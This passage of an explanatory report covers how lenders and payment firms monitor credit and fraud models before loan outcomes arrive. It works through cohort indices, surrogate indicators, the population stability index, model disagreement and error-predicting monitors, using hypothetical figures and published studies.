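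Upstart's method is far more elaborate, and its many variables would catch some changes in the kind of borrower. The company says its models are designed to guard against overfitting, but that is a different problem from the link between cohort, age and date. Upstart mentions no separate term for cohort or model version in its description of the index. The index could therefore absorb some of the differences between cohorts or model versions, and outsiders can't tell how much.

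The index has also been above 1.0 since February 2022, nearly five years, which needs explaining. Unemployment was only 4.3% in January 2026, according to Upstart's activity log for the index, but Americans saved just 3.6% of their income the month before. The low savings rate fits the company's account of stretched borrowers. Upstart also reports that the index correlates strongly with savings, inflation and interest rates. This gives the account some support, but series that drift in the same direction for years will correlate whether or not one drives the other. An index built from other lenders' loans that showed the same pattern would be better evidence.

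The cause matters less for pricing the next loan. If all loans default 1.5 times as often as the baseline, the lender should raise its default estimates by half, whatever the cause. The cause does matter when only one group's estimates are wrong, because applying the same multiplier to everyone then overcharges borrowers outside that group and undercharges those in it.

Until July 2026, Upstart revised the whole series every week as new payments arrived. It now leaves a reading unchanged unless it finds an error or makes a major upgrade to the index, which lets an investor see what the company believed on a given date. In February 2026, it also re-dated partial write-offs to the borrower's first missed payments and applied the change to all past cohorts. The company said long-term levels stayed broadly the same, but such a change can move losses between months and alter the apparent timing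 of a downturn.

### Testing every loan age at once

Upstart's *Parallel Timing Curve Calibration* describes a second method for getting results sooner. It begins with a case in which early losses mislead. A model may overestimate losses in the first six months of a loan and underestimate them after that. Losses then look better than expected at month 6 but turn out worse later.

To avoid this, Upstart has each new model "re-underwrite" every outstanding loan at launch. The model predicts the risk of default and early repayment for each remaining month, and the company compares these predictions with what borrowers do as payments come in. Because the outstanding loans include every loan age, the company can test its predictions for all ages with a single month of data, although Upstart says it may need a few months to rule out the possibility that one month was unusual.

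The hypothetical lender has 36 cohorts outstanding. If it expects 100 defaults from each cohort in its first year and 120 over the next two years, it should see about 220 defaults a month across all 36, give or take 15. If 264 occur in the first month after launch, the new model is probably underestimating risk. The loans that the new model approved would show no defaults for three months.

However, older models approved most of the loans in this test. If the new model is the first to approve students, the older cohorts contain none, and the test can't show how students behave in month 20. In any one month, each loan age also belongs to a single cohort, so excess defaults at month 20 could come from a wrong estimate for that age or from an unusually bad cohort. Several months of results help separate the two, because the cohort ages while its borrowers stay the same.

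### When a model follows its own early readings

Upstart regularly recalibrates its lending model to its latest estimate of economic conditions, so a noisy reading affects who gets a loan. In the third quarter of 2025, the index rose by almost 0.2 points and then fell back. Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records that the model responded by approving fewer applicants and charging higher interest. The conversion rate, roughly the share of applicants who end up with a loan, fell from 23.9% to 20.6%, and fee revenue was about 6% below what the company had expected. Lending came to about $2.9 billion, below the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals*.

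On the call, Girouard said the system was behaving exactly as designed, and later that it was "maybe overreacting", which he preferred to underreacting. Gu partly blamed real volatility, but also the model's design and *sampling variance*, the chance variation in a limited number of loans. He expected changes made since the start of the quarter to halve the unwanted monthly swings. Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) reports that an investor sued in April 2026, alleging that the version called Model 22 was calibrated too conservatively. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) concerns lost revenue this time, rather than losses on bad loans, including a cut in the company's 2025 revenue forecast from about $1.055 billion to $1.035 billion.

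Any lender that acts on young cohorts can react sooner only by accepting more noise. With 100 expected defaults a month, the hypothetical lender's index would move by about 10% by chance alone. Averaging three months reduces that to about 6%, but a real jump then takes three months to show up in full. Upstart has many more loans and therefore less of this noise, but according to Gu it still has enough to matter.

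Overreaction can also make a model look better than it is. If the model priced its summer 2025 loans for an index of 1.6 and the true level was 1.4, those loans would default 12.5% less often than predicted. Investors would see an excellent cohort, even though the model had overestimated the index and rejected borrowers it should have accepted.

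## Early indicators that stand in for the final outcome

Cohort curves don't help in the first three months of a loan, but borrowers heading for default often show signs of trouble by then. An early one is a missed first payment, which for a loan made on 10 January shows up on 10 February. It is a crude sign, since some borrowers miss the payment because they mistyped an account number and others because they never meant to pay. Counting borrowers who are 30 days overdue by month 3 leaves out those who forgot a payment and soon made it. Requests for hardship terms, such as smaller instalments, can reveal trouble before a borrower misses a payment. But the number of requests also depends on how easy it is to ask, so adding a button to the lender's app may increase it even if nobody is worse off.

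To use these *early indicators*, the lender has to know how often each one ends in default. At the end of April 2026 the January loans are three months old, and the loans made from May 2024 to April 2025 have matured. Suppose the lender sorts both sets by their status at month 3, putting each borrower in the highest row that applies:

| Status at month 3 | Mature loans | Defaults within 12 months | Default rate | January 2026 loans | Predicted defaults |
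|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days overdue | 720 | 360 | 50% | 90 | 45 |
| Asked for hardship terms | 480 | 120 | 25% | 50 | 12.5 |
| Missed first payment, then caught up | 1,200 | 180 | 15% | 120 | 18 |
| None of these | 21,600 | 540 | 2.5% | 1,740 | 43.5 |
| All | 24,000 | 1,200 | 5% | 2,000 | 119 |

The last column applies the old default rates to the new loans and gives 119 defaults, or about 6%. The lender has this forecast in April, but the forecasts of 110 and 136 relied on 38 defaults that it had to wait until July to see. No single indicator would have been enough, because half of the borrowers with older loans who were 30 days overdue recovered, and 45% of the defaults came from people with a clean record at month 3.

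### From indicators to an index

The forecast of 119 comes from a simple *surrogate index*. In medicine, a surrogate is an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, as a blood count may stand in for survival. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining many surrogates into one prediction in 2019. Let Y be the final outcome, S the early indicators and X what the lender knew when the borrower applied. The index is the average outcome of past borrowers with the same S and X:

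h(S, X) = E[Y | S, X]

The lender builds and uses it as follows:

1. It learns h from mature cohorts, for which it has S, X and Y.
2. It calculates h for every loan in a young cohort, for which it has only S and X.
3. It averages the results to forecast the cohort's default rate.
4. To compare two policies, it assigns borrowers to them at random and subtracts one group's average from the other's.

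The table above leaves out X. An index that includes X might give a missed payment more weight if the borrower has an irregular income, and the lender can use any prediction method to learn the index.

Suppose the lender lets a random half of 6,000 new borrowers choose their payment date. After three months, the index predicts 150 defaults among the 3,000 with a fixed date and 131 among the 3,000 who could choose. Chance moves this predicted difference by about 7, so a gap of 19 is fairly convincing. The same gap in actual defaults at month 12 would be weak evidence, because chance moves that difference by about 17. The predicted difference varies less because the index doesn't include anything that happens to borrowers after month 3.

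That extra precision is real only if the index is valid. For *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They warn that the confidence intervals around such predictions are often too narrow because they leave out the risk that the index is wrong.

### Three assumptions

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) gives three assumptions under which the difference in the index equals the difference in final outcomes.

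**No confounding** means that among borrowers with the same X, chance alone decides who gets which policy, and everyone could have got either. The assumption fails if branch staff offer flexible payment dates to customers they trust, because those customers would have repaid anyway. It also fails with a fixed cut-off, because applicants above it never get a loan.

**Surrogacy** assumes that once the lender knows S and X, knowing which policy a borrower was under doesn't improve its forecast of Y. A loan with a low interest rate for six months and a high one afterwards breaks this assumption. At month 3 its borrowers look just like those on a steady rate, but some will struggle when the rate goes up.

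**Comparability** means that the link from S and X to Y is the same for the young loans as for the mature ones. In a recession, fewer of the borrowers who are 30 days overdue catch up, and their default rate might rise from 50% to 65%. A change in measurement can also alter the link. If the payment system starts retrying failed payments automatically, fewer borrowers miss their first payment, and those who still do are in worse financial trouble.

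Random assignment satisfies the first assumption, but a lender can't prove the other two from the early data. Yang and colleagues show that weaker assumptions are enough if the lender only wants to choose the better policy. The effect estimated from the index can then be the wrong size, provided its direction is right for every kind of borrower. A lender that overestimates a benefit still picks the right policy, although it may set aside too little money for losses.

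### A payment holiday that misleads

In what is called the *surrogate paradox*, a policy improves an indicator that normally accompanies good outcomes but makes the final outcome worse.

Imagine that the lender lets a random 2,000 of 4,000 new borrowers skip their second and third instalments. Interest keeps running, so when payments resume the instalment is $356 instead of $332. The lender applies its index at month 3 and then waits for the real defaults:

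| Status at month 3 | Borrowers without holiday | Their defaults | Borrowers with holiday | Defaults predicted | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days overdue | 60 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Asked for hardship terms | 40 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Missed first payment, then caught up | 100 | 15 | 120 | 18 | 27 |
| None of these | 1,800 | 45 | 1,848 | 46 | 80 |
| All | 2,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 77 | 120 |

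At month 3 the payment holiday seems to prevent 23 defaults, but by month 12 it has caused 20. Most of the error comes from borrowers with a clean record at month 3, who default at a rate of 4.3% instead of 2.5%. By then an ordinary borrower has had three instalments to pay and a borrower on holiday has had only one, so a clean record is weaker evidence that the borrower on holiday will keep paying. The harm from the larger instalments also comes after the lender's month-3 measurement.

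If the lender trusts the index and gives every borrower a holiday for a year, it causes about 240 extra defaults, at a cost of some $2 million. It could take the reading at month 5 instead, when borrowers on holiday have also had three instalments to pay. That would make the records comparable, but it might still miss much of the harm from the larger instalments. (The figures are invented, and a real payment holiday might well help people.)

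Yang and colleagues met a similar problem at the Boston Globe. In August 2018 the newspaper gave 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers an eight-week discount, from $6.93 to $4.99 a week. The researchers built indices from revenue and the articles each subscriber read, using between one and six months of data. After one month, no discounted subscriber had yet faced the return to full price. The one-month index misjudged the discount's effect, and a targeting policy based on it did no better than giving nobody a discount.

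The longer indices did better. In a later comparison, the policy learned from the six-month index earned $8 less per subscriber than the policy the researchers would have learned from actual revenue over 18 months, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. Policies based on early revenue alone did not detectably beat the status quo. However, the two 18-month policies differed for 28% of subscribers, and Sigerson and colleagues point out that the comparison had little statistical power. The researchers say the newspaper gained $4 million to $5 million over three years, but that figure is itself a projection from the index.

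### How well indices have worked

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) reports the largest test, which covered 200 experiments on recommendation algorithms at the streaming company Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used the first 14 days of data to predict how each of 1,098 test versions would compare with the existing version over 63 days. The predictions and the actual 63-day results led to the same statistical conclusion (better, worse or no clear difference) about 95% of the time.

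That figure makes the index look better than it is, because about 79% of the 63-day readings showed no clear difference. A rule that never found any effect would have agreed with them 79% of the time. Two other measures cover the cases in which Netflix would have launched something. Of the arms that the index favoured, 79% also won on the 63-day data, which is its *precision*. The index favoured 65% of the arms that won on the 63-day data, which is its *recall*. (The abstract uses "recall" for both numbers, but the main text distinguishes them.) The index never favoured an arm that turned out to be significantly worse.

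Zhang and colleagues conclude that speed probably makes up for the missed winners, since running about 53% more two-week experiments would bring the same total gain. A lender can't count on this because it runs few experiments and a bad policy costs it money for years. Netflix's outcome was also easier to predict because it was a daily average over 63 days that included the 14 days of early data, while the lender must predict defaults from a period in which there are none.

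Meta's test is closer to credit, because its outcome was nonpayment. Darmon and colleagues compared the effects that a model predicted early with the effects that later appeared, in 22 past experiments with 27 arms. The predicted effects accounted for 82% of the variation in the actual ones, and in 23 of the 27 arms they pointed in the right direction. The predictions for individual customers were poor, and the size of the effect in any one arm was hard to foretell. Meta therefore uses the model to decide whether a change helps or hurts and waits for the mature result when it needs an exact figure. (The company altered the published numbers slightly for confidentiality but says the overall picture is the same.)

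The direction was wrong in four of 27 cases, or about one in seven. Some of those four may be tiny effects that changed sign by chance, which would do little harm. The lender would want to know whether the four had anything in common.

The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that reversals, where the early and final effects go in opposite directions, are rare. They thought published work exaggerates them because they make interesting papers. They named three areas where reversals are more common: content quality, aggressive monetization of online games, and pricing. Facebook, for example, removed some quality rules from its ranking for a random group of users. Those users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Pricing should be a lender's main concern, because raising an interest rate brings in money at once but may cause defaults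 later.

The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest index, the early value of the outcome itself, except for rare, one-off events such as default. Their general optimism rests on uneven evidence, because companies tend to stop experiments that are going badly and so seldom learn how they would have ended.

### Hidden causes behind the indicators

An index can fail even when a policy affects default only through the indicators. Suppose people with no savings are more likely both to miss their first payment and to default later. The lender sends a text message before the first instalment, and 60 of the 100 borrowers who would have missed it and then caught up now pay on time. The index lowers the estimated risk for each of the 60 from 15% to 2.5%, and so predicts seven or eight fewer defaults. But the message doesn't increase their savings, and if they still default at 15%, it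 prevents no defaults.

Savings are a hidden *confounder* here, a common cause of the indicator and the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of free time, which makes people both watch more films and keep their subscription. The paper proposes learning the index from past experiments instead of ordinary records. If the lender has run many randomized experiments that changed the number of missed first payments, it can see how much defaults changed in response. Savings can't explain that change, because random assignment gave each group about the same savings.

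Random assignment never balances small groups perfectly, though. A group that happens to have more people without savings will have more missed payments and more defaults, so the misleading link between the two returns. One remedy is to split each experiment in two and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same chance imbalance can't affect both. Bibaut and colleagues use this splitting to learn more flexible indices. The method still needs at least as many long experiments as the index has indicators, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and few companies have that many.

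*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need an archive of experiments. It uses two extra variables that reflect the hidden cause but aren't affected by the policy, and don't influence the outcome, in ways that would distort the comparison. For a lender, these might be an applicant's bank balance before applying and their answer to a later survey question about budgeting.

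They tested it on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. They split the data from a randomised trial, hid the final outcome in one half and the treatment in the other, and tried to recover the programme's effect on weekly earnings in the fourth year:

| Method | Estimated effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full trial | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Standard surrogate index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
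| Proximal index | $16.43 | $7.92 |

The proximal index came much closer to the trial's result, but its 95% interval runs from about $1 to $32 and includes the standard estimate. Both halves also came from the same trial, so they were comparable by design. Hung and Chen still have to assume that the treatment works only through the indicators, so their method wouldn't have worked for the payment holiday.

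Noise is a related problem with a different remedy. Financial strain may be what leads to default, and a missed payment is only a rough measure of it. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, show that such noise makes an index underestimate long-term effects, and that adding indicators reduces the error. If k indicators measure the same strain equally well and their errors are independent, the index recovers this share of the true effect:

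k × σ<sub>S</sub>² / (k × σ<sub>S</sub>² + σ<sub>E</sub>²)

Here σ<sub>S</sub>² is the variance of the strain and σ<sub>E</sub>² is the variance of the noise. If the noise variance is three times the strain variance, one indicator recovers 25% of the effect, nine recover 75% and 27 recover 90%. The researchers recommend ridge regression, which keeps all the indicators but shrinks their weights, rather than picking the few that look best.

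In data from GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work, an index of early indicators came closer to the measured effect in the ninth year when it included more indicators and more years of data. The best version used eight of the nine years, so it saved only one year of waiting. Adding indicators also doesn't remove a confounder like savings, since Lal and colleagues assume that the policy affects the outcome only through the hidden strain. The experts at the workshop distrusted indices with many components because managers want to know why an index changed.

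### When the indicator becomes a target

A lender may also try to improve an indicator directly. Suppose its staff start calling everyone who has missed the first payment. In a normal cohort of 2,000, they persuade 40 of the 60 borrowers who would have been 30 days overdue to catch up just in time. Those 40 move from the 50% row of the table to the 15% row, and the index falls from 100 defaults to 86, but 100 borrowers will still default if the calls only postpone the defaults.

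One of the experts called the same thing "metric gaming". A company finds that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but the company can no longer use it to tell who likes the product.

A model trained on early arrears improves the early figures through its choice of borrowers, much as the British lender's examiners did under their bonus. If the lender uses early indicators as provisional training labels, as Meta did, good early figures partly result from the training and can't serve as an independent check on it.

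The remedy is to use some indicators only for monitoring. The lender might train its model and set staff targets on missed payments, but reserve another indicator for monitoring, such as whether borrowers take out new loans elsewhere in their first three months. Suppose that, out of every 2,000 borrowers, the number who are 30 days overdue falls from 60 to 20, while the number taking out new loans elsewhere rises from its usual 150 to 190. Some borrowers may be using the new loans to keep up their payments to the lender.

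Reserving an indicator for monitoring makes the model a little less accurate, because the model can't learn from it. The indicator also becomes a less reliable check if the lender uses it to choose between models. A lender that tries 20 candidates and releases the one with the least new borrowing has optimised for low new borrowing too. It is safer to use the reserved indicator to start an investigation, and to let the custodian of the records hold the data.

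### Checking the index when a cohort matures

In January 2027 the lender can compare what the index predicted for the January 2026 loans with what happened. For this it needs the prediction as it stood in April, along with the version of the index. Darmon and colleagues found that teams at Meta often hadn't logged the early measure in advance and had to work out afterwards how to match it to the outcomes. Suppose the lender did log it, and finds this:

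| Status at month 3 | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days overdue | 90 | 45 | 44 |
| Asked for hardship terms | 50 | 12.5 | 13 |
| Missed first payment, then caught up | 120 | 18 | 19 |
| None of these | 1,740 | 43.5 | 60 |
| All | 2,000 | 119 | 136 |

The index was accurate for borrowers who were already in trouble but predicted too few defaults among the rest. Chance moves a count of 43.5 by about 6.5, so an excess of 16.5 deserves attention. Something may have gone wrong after month 3, such as a wave of layoffs, or the model may have begun to approve people who run into trouble later. A single cohort is weak grounds for adding 17 defaults to every new forecast. Darmon and colleagues prove that correcting an early measure that was already adequate only increases its error.

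An index that forecasts cohorts well can still be wrong about a policy's effect. In the payment holiday example, the index was exactly right about the 2,000 borrowers without a holiday. The lender therefore has to follow both randomly assigned groups to maturity, even after it has made its decision, and compare the predicted difference in defaults with the actual one. Yang and colleagues warn that a hidden confounder, such as savings, can make it misleading to check instead whether the policy still predicts default once the indicators are taken into account.

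With several policies, the lender can fit a line through the results:

actual effect = γ<sub>0</sub> + γ<sub>1</sub> × predicted effect

If the index is right on average, γ<sub>0</sub> is zero and the slope, γ<sub>1</sub>, is one. Meta's slope was 0.98. A slope of 0.5 would mean real effects are typically half as large as predicted, so the lender could halve its next prediction. Darmon and colleagues consider such a line unreliable with fewer than five comparisons and usually stable with ten or more. A lender that runs two experiments a year needs five years to collect ten, and by then the early ones may be about products it no longer sells.

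The check on the January cohort also comes late. By the end of January 2027, the lender has already applied its index to nine younger cohorts. It can test part of the index at month 6, when many of the borrowers who were 30 days overdue at month 3 have either defaulted or recovered. But this test would have missed the error in the January prediction, because the extra defaults came from borrowers with clean records, most of whom were still paying then.

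## Checks that need no outcomes at all

A borrower can't miss a payment before one is due, so even the earliest indicator takes a month to arrive. By then the lender has made another 2,000 loans. A few checks can start on the day of the decision because they use only the applications, the scores and the reactions of the lender's own staff:

| What the lender watches | A change worth investigating | A possible cause |
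|---|---|---|
| Single inputs | 500 of 5,000 applicants have a yearly income below $6,000 | A payroll company has begun to send monthly figures |
| Mix of inputs | Short credit histories rise from 25% to 50% of borrowers | Advertising on a student website |
| Scores | The average predicted risk of approved borrowers rises from 5% to 6% | Riskier applicants, or a fault in an input |
| Agreement between models | Last year's model would have decided 9% of cases differently, up from 3% | Applicants unlike those in the training data |
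| Staff reactions | Branch managers override 5% of refusals, up from 2% | Staff know something that is missing from the data |

These checks work best on problems like the income fault. The lender would refuse most of the 500 applicants because they look very poor, so no later outcome would reveal the mistake. A rule that holds back every application with an income below $6,000 catches it within hours. Staff reactions take days to weeks, according to Solozobov, who notes that a change of policy or staffing can also change them.

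### The population stability index

Lenders commonly use the *population stability index* (PSI) to measure how far the mix of cases has moved. The lender sorts borrowers into bands, for example by credit score, and compares each band's share this month, a, with its expected share, e, usually taken from the training data:

PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors have the same sign, so every band that grows or shrinks adds to the total, and identical shares give zero.

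| Credit score | Expected share | Share this month | Contribution to PSI | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 660 | 20% | 30% | 0.04 | 8% |
| 660 to 719 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 5% |
| 720 and over | 30% | 20% | 0.04 | 3% |

The index is 0.08, well below the customary alarm level of 0.2, but the new mix raises expected defaults in a cohort of 2,000 from 100 to 110. If the shares had moved the other way, from the third column to the second, the index would still be 0.08, but the lender could expect ten fewer defaults. The index measures the size of a change, not whether it is harmful.

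The alarm level of 0.2 is a rule of thumb, and Solozobov points out that it has no known error rate. With B bands and n borrowers, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n. That is 0.001 for 2,000 borrowers in three bands, but 0.09, nearly half the alarm level, for a branch that makes 100 loans a month and uses ten bands. A serious fault can also leave PSI far below 0.2. Suppose incomes fall into three bands with shares of 20%, 50% and 30%, and a tenth of all applicants drop into the lowest band because their incomes arrive as monthly figures. The shares become 28%, 45% and 27%, and PSI is only 0.04.

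The result also depends on which month the lender uses for comparison. Suppose the share of borrowers below 660 rises by 1.5 percentage points every month and the share in the safest band falls by the same amount. If the lender compares each month with the previous one, the index stays at about 0.002, which is no more than chance would produce, but if it compares each month with the one before the rise began, the index reaches 0.28 after a year. A lender that retrains monthly and updates its comparison data each time can therefore miss a slow drift.

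Keeping the same comparison data for years has the opposite drawback. As a stress test, Solozobov trained a model on Lending Club loans from 2008 and monitored it on real loans up to 2018, 1.37 million in all. The index for the inputs was already 0.51 in 2009, and the combined alert was "critical" every year from 2011 onwards. Between 2012 and 2017, the index barely changed, from 1.65 to 1.68, while the default rate rose from 16% to 27%.

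### Why a doubled risk can leave no trace

Suppose energy prices jump and every borrower's risk of default doubles. Applicants still report the same incomes and debts, and their credit scores don't change. The three bands keep their shares of 20%, 50% and 30%, so each term of the index is 0 × ln(1) and the total is zero. The model's scores don't change either, since it calculates them from the same inputs. The cohort will have 200 defaults instead of 100, but every check on inputs and scores will give a normal result.

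A better index would not help. If P(X) is unchanged, no method that uses only inputs and scores can detect a change in P(Y|X).

An alarm calculated only from inputs and scores cannot detect a change in risk that leaves the applications unchanged, no matter how much data or what formula it uses. Suppose two lenders receive exactly the same applications and use the same model, but risk has doubled for the second lender's applicants. Both lenders get the same scores, so the alarm's result is the same for both. If the alarm goes off in 5% of ordinary months, it will also go off in 5% of the months in which risk has doubled. A lender could make it go off in every month of doubled risk only by making it go off in every ordinary month too.

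The result applies only to the inputs X that the lender measures, so monitoring more inputs can reveal more changes. When a rival app began lending to people with short credit histories, the first lender couldn't see the extra debt. But those people had applied to the rival, and a credit bureau may have a record of that. If the lender adds "recent applications elsewhere" to the inputs it monitors, the same event shows up as a change in P(X), even if the model never uses the new input. The limit also doesn't apply to a missed first payment, because that isn't an input.

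Many real changes also affect the inputs to some extent. A recession, for example, makes borrowers riskier and changes who applies for a loan. Changes in fraud are harder to detect from the inputs because fraudsters deliberately imitate ordinary customers, and the better they do it, the less the inputs change.

### Estimating performance from the model's own confidence

An index of 0.08 doesn't tell a manager how many loans will go bad. *Confidence-based performance estimation* gives an answer in defaults. Like Prati and de Faria's early count of pending cases, it treats the model's predictions as true probabilities, so 100 borrowers with a predicted risk of 8% count as eight future defaulters. From such counts the lender can estimate the default rate, or how many defaulters a rule would catch, before any outcome arrives. (Solozobov names NannyML as the main open-source tool for this.)

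The method works well when the mix of borrowers changes but the default rate within each band stays the same. Under that condition, it correctly gives 110 defaults for the shares in the PSI table.

For a default rate, the estimate is

(p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>) / n

where p<sub>i</sub> is the model's prediction for borrower i. This is simply the model's own average prediction, so it can never contradict a miscalibrated model.

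Other measures are sometimes luckier. Suppose the lender phones the 400 borrowers with the lowest credit scores before their first instalment and wants to know what share of future defaulters it is reaching:

| Credit score | Borrowers | Defaults, by the model's predictions | Defaults if every risk doubles | Defaults if only the safest band gets riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 660 | 400 | 32 | 64 | 32 |
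| 660 to 719 | 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 720 and over | 600 | 18 | 36 | 78 |
| All | 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 160 |
| Share of defaulters phoned | | 32% | 32% | 20% |

The method estimates 32% in all three cases. This is correct when every risk doubles, even though the estimated number of defaults is half the true number, but badly wrong when the extra defaults come from people with good credit scores.

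The lender can first correct the predictions against mature loans. If the January 2025 cohort defaulted at 6% when the model had predicted 5%, multiplying all predictions by 1.2 turns an estimate of 100 defaults into 120. This removes errors that existed a year ago but misses those caused by changes since then. According to Solozobov, bias under concept drift typically makes a model look better than it is, so the estimate tends to be most overoptimistic when the lender needs a warning.

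### Disagreement between models

Two models trained on the same loans usually agree about familiar applicants and differ about unfamiliar ones, where each has to extrapolate. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues presented D3M at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It monitors disagreement among models to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. Solozobov cites their argument that existing detectors are prone to false alarms when a shift does no damage.

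The hypothetical lender might compare two models that reach different decisions on 3% of ordinary applicants, or 150 of 5,000. Chance moves that count by about 12. If all wages rise by 3%, the stability index for income goes up, but the count raises no alarm as long as each model's decisions stay the same. If the student website then brings in half of all applicants, and the models disagree on 15% of the students, the count rises to 450, far more than chance would explain.

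A high count doesn't show which model is wrong. A low count is only weak reassurance, because two models that learned from the same few students may share the same mistake. If all risks double while applicants look the same, the count stays at 150.

Solozobov rates disagreement between models as moderately good at detecting concept drift. That can be true when the inputs also change, or when one of the models was trained on newer outcomes. A version trained on this year's defaults may well disagree with last year's version because risks have changed, but that warning depends on the new outcomes and can't arrive before they do.

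### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

*Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, by Sethi, Gupta and colleagues at Mastercard, describes PRODEM, a method that trains a second model to predict the mistakes of the first. The model in use is fairly simple because it has to be fast and easy to explain, but the second model can be larger because it only monitors. It receives the same inputs and learns both to reproduce the first model's score and to estimate the probability that the first model's decision is wrong.

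Adding up the predicted mistakes gives estimated error counts. If the first model flags a payment as fraud and the second predicts that this is a mistake, the payment counts as a false positive. PRODEM raises an alarm when either the estimated number of false positives or the ratio of false to correct flags exceeds its baseline by more than 25%. It also raises an alarm when the estimated share of fraud caught, by value, falls below 75% of its baseline.

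The researchers used nine months of data from two sources, one with over 3 million card payments a month and one with about 5 million card accounts. They trained the first model on months 1 and 2 and the second on month 3, then tested both on the remaining six months. On card payments, 66% of the errors that PRODEM predicted were real, and it found 64% of all errors. For the best simpler method, which used the uncertainty of the first model's scores, 51% of predicted errors were real, and it found 48% of all errors. PRODEM raised its alarm in the fourth test month on both data sets. The best alternatives raised theirs in the fifth month, and a standard test for changes in the inputs did so in the sixth.

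The estimates themselves were uneven:

| Change from first to sixth test month | Actual | Estimated by PRODEM |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments, false positives | +201% | +170% |
| Card payments, share of fraud value caught | −56% | −34% |
| Accounts, false positives | +173% | +144% |
| Accounts, share of fraud value caught | −32% | −51% |

PRODEM estimated false positives fairly well, but it understated the decline in the share of fraud caught on one data set and overstated it on the other. The printed formula for that share divides the value of fraud that the system probably caught by the value of all fraud, which it calculates from the true labels. Nobody has those labels during the blind period, so the formula can't be used as printed. This may be a misprint, because the company could use PRODEM's own estimate of missed fraud instead. The estimates of false positives don't have this problem.

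The test's timing is a second difficulty. Sethi and colleagues say that fraud labels take one to six months to arrive, yet their test begins immediately after the month that trained the second model. In use, the company would have to wait for that month's labels, and the last of them might arrive only as the six-month test ended, so the early warning would shrink or disappear. Two alarms on two data sets are also too few to estimate how often PRODEM would raise a false one.

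The delay would be an even bigger problem for a lender that retrains monthly. The lender learns a model's errors long after replacing that model, so a second model trained on those errors would reflect the weaknesses of a model no longer in use. The second model would also have the same limit as every other method here, because it calculates its predictions from the inputs.

### Scoring the evidence

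Solozobov takes a different approach and asks how much a company still knows about its system as the last confirmed outcomes grow older. The answer is a score between 0 and 1:

S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

C is the share of decisions with a confirmed outcome. F is freshness, which decays by about 2% a day. R is the model's reliability, and P measures how closely current cases resemble the original cases. A is a penalty that lowers the score when C or R is too low. A score under 0.5 counts as insufficient evidence.

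The main test used 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent, and a deliberately simple model. After 30 days without any added drift, the four components were 0.88, 0.55, 0.18 and 0.65, which gives a score of 0.52. Solozobov also simulated blind periods of up to 180 days:

| Length of blind period | No drift | Covariate shift | Concept drift with a changed base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
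| 30 days | 0.510 | 0.484 | 0.424 |
| 60 days | 0.418 | 0.346 | 0.242 |
| 90 days | 0.325 | 0.224 | 0.110 |
| 180 days | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

These figures follow from decay formulas that Solozobov set in advance, so they are not measurements of real systems. The formulas suit fraud better than loans. After a year, freshness would be below 0.001, so a lender that always waits twelve months for outcomes would score near zero however its model performed. The lender would have to choose a slower decay rate, and that choice would largely determine its score.

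In the more informative experiment, Solozobov tested whether the score could warn of drift when R and P came from checks without outcomes. Solozobov added random noise to three inputs, and the score fell clearly in all five monthly windows, whether or not the fraud labels were also altered. This was an easy test, because the noise was strong enough to push the measure of input drift to its worst possible value in the first window. In a third version, Solozobov left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more frauds as genuine. The score calculated without outcomes didn't change in any of the five windows. In the last window it was 0.294, while the score calculated with outcomes had dropped to 0.008.

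The follow-up on Lending Club loans showed the same pattern. Noise raised the index for the inputs by as much as 1.84, although in 2013 it also moved both measures of the model's uncertainty closer to normal. Solozobov then reversed the outcomes of up to 25% of loans, and none of the monitors' readings changed. They had to stay the same because the monitors don't use outcomes, so the test confirms that the software works as designed but adds no evidence to the proof above.

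Both papers are preprints by a single author, and both use artificial drift rather than real drift. They also credit PRODEM to the wrong researchers. The score's dimensions may still help a lender organise its reports, but neither paper tests whether using the score leads to better decisions.

### What companies monitor in practice

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on how organisations monitor machine learning in use. Changes in inputs and in predictions were among the properties that most sources covered. Only two sources described monitoring concept drift, the fewest for any of the 15 properties in the review.

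That number somewhat exaggerates the neglect. Of the 94 sources, 38 deal only with generative AI, where companies mostly monitor the quality and safety of the text, and 39 are the websites of monitoring tools. A company that compares predictions with outcomes once they arrive will also see the effects of concept drift, but the review counts this as monitoring predictive performance, which is common among the sources. Still, two is very few out of the 56 sources that aren't limited to generative AI. Fifteen sources named late or missing outcomes as a problem, and eight offered help with some part of it.

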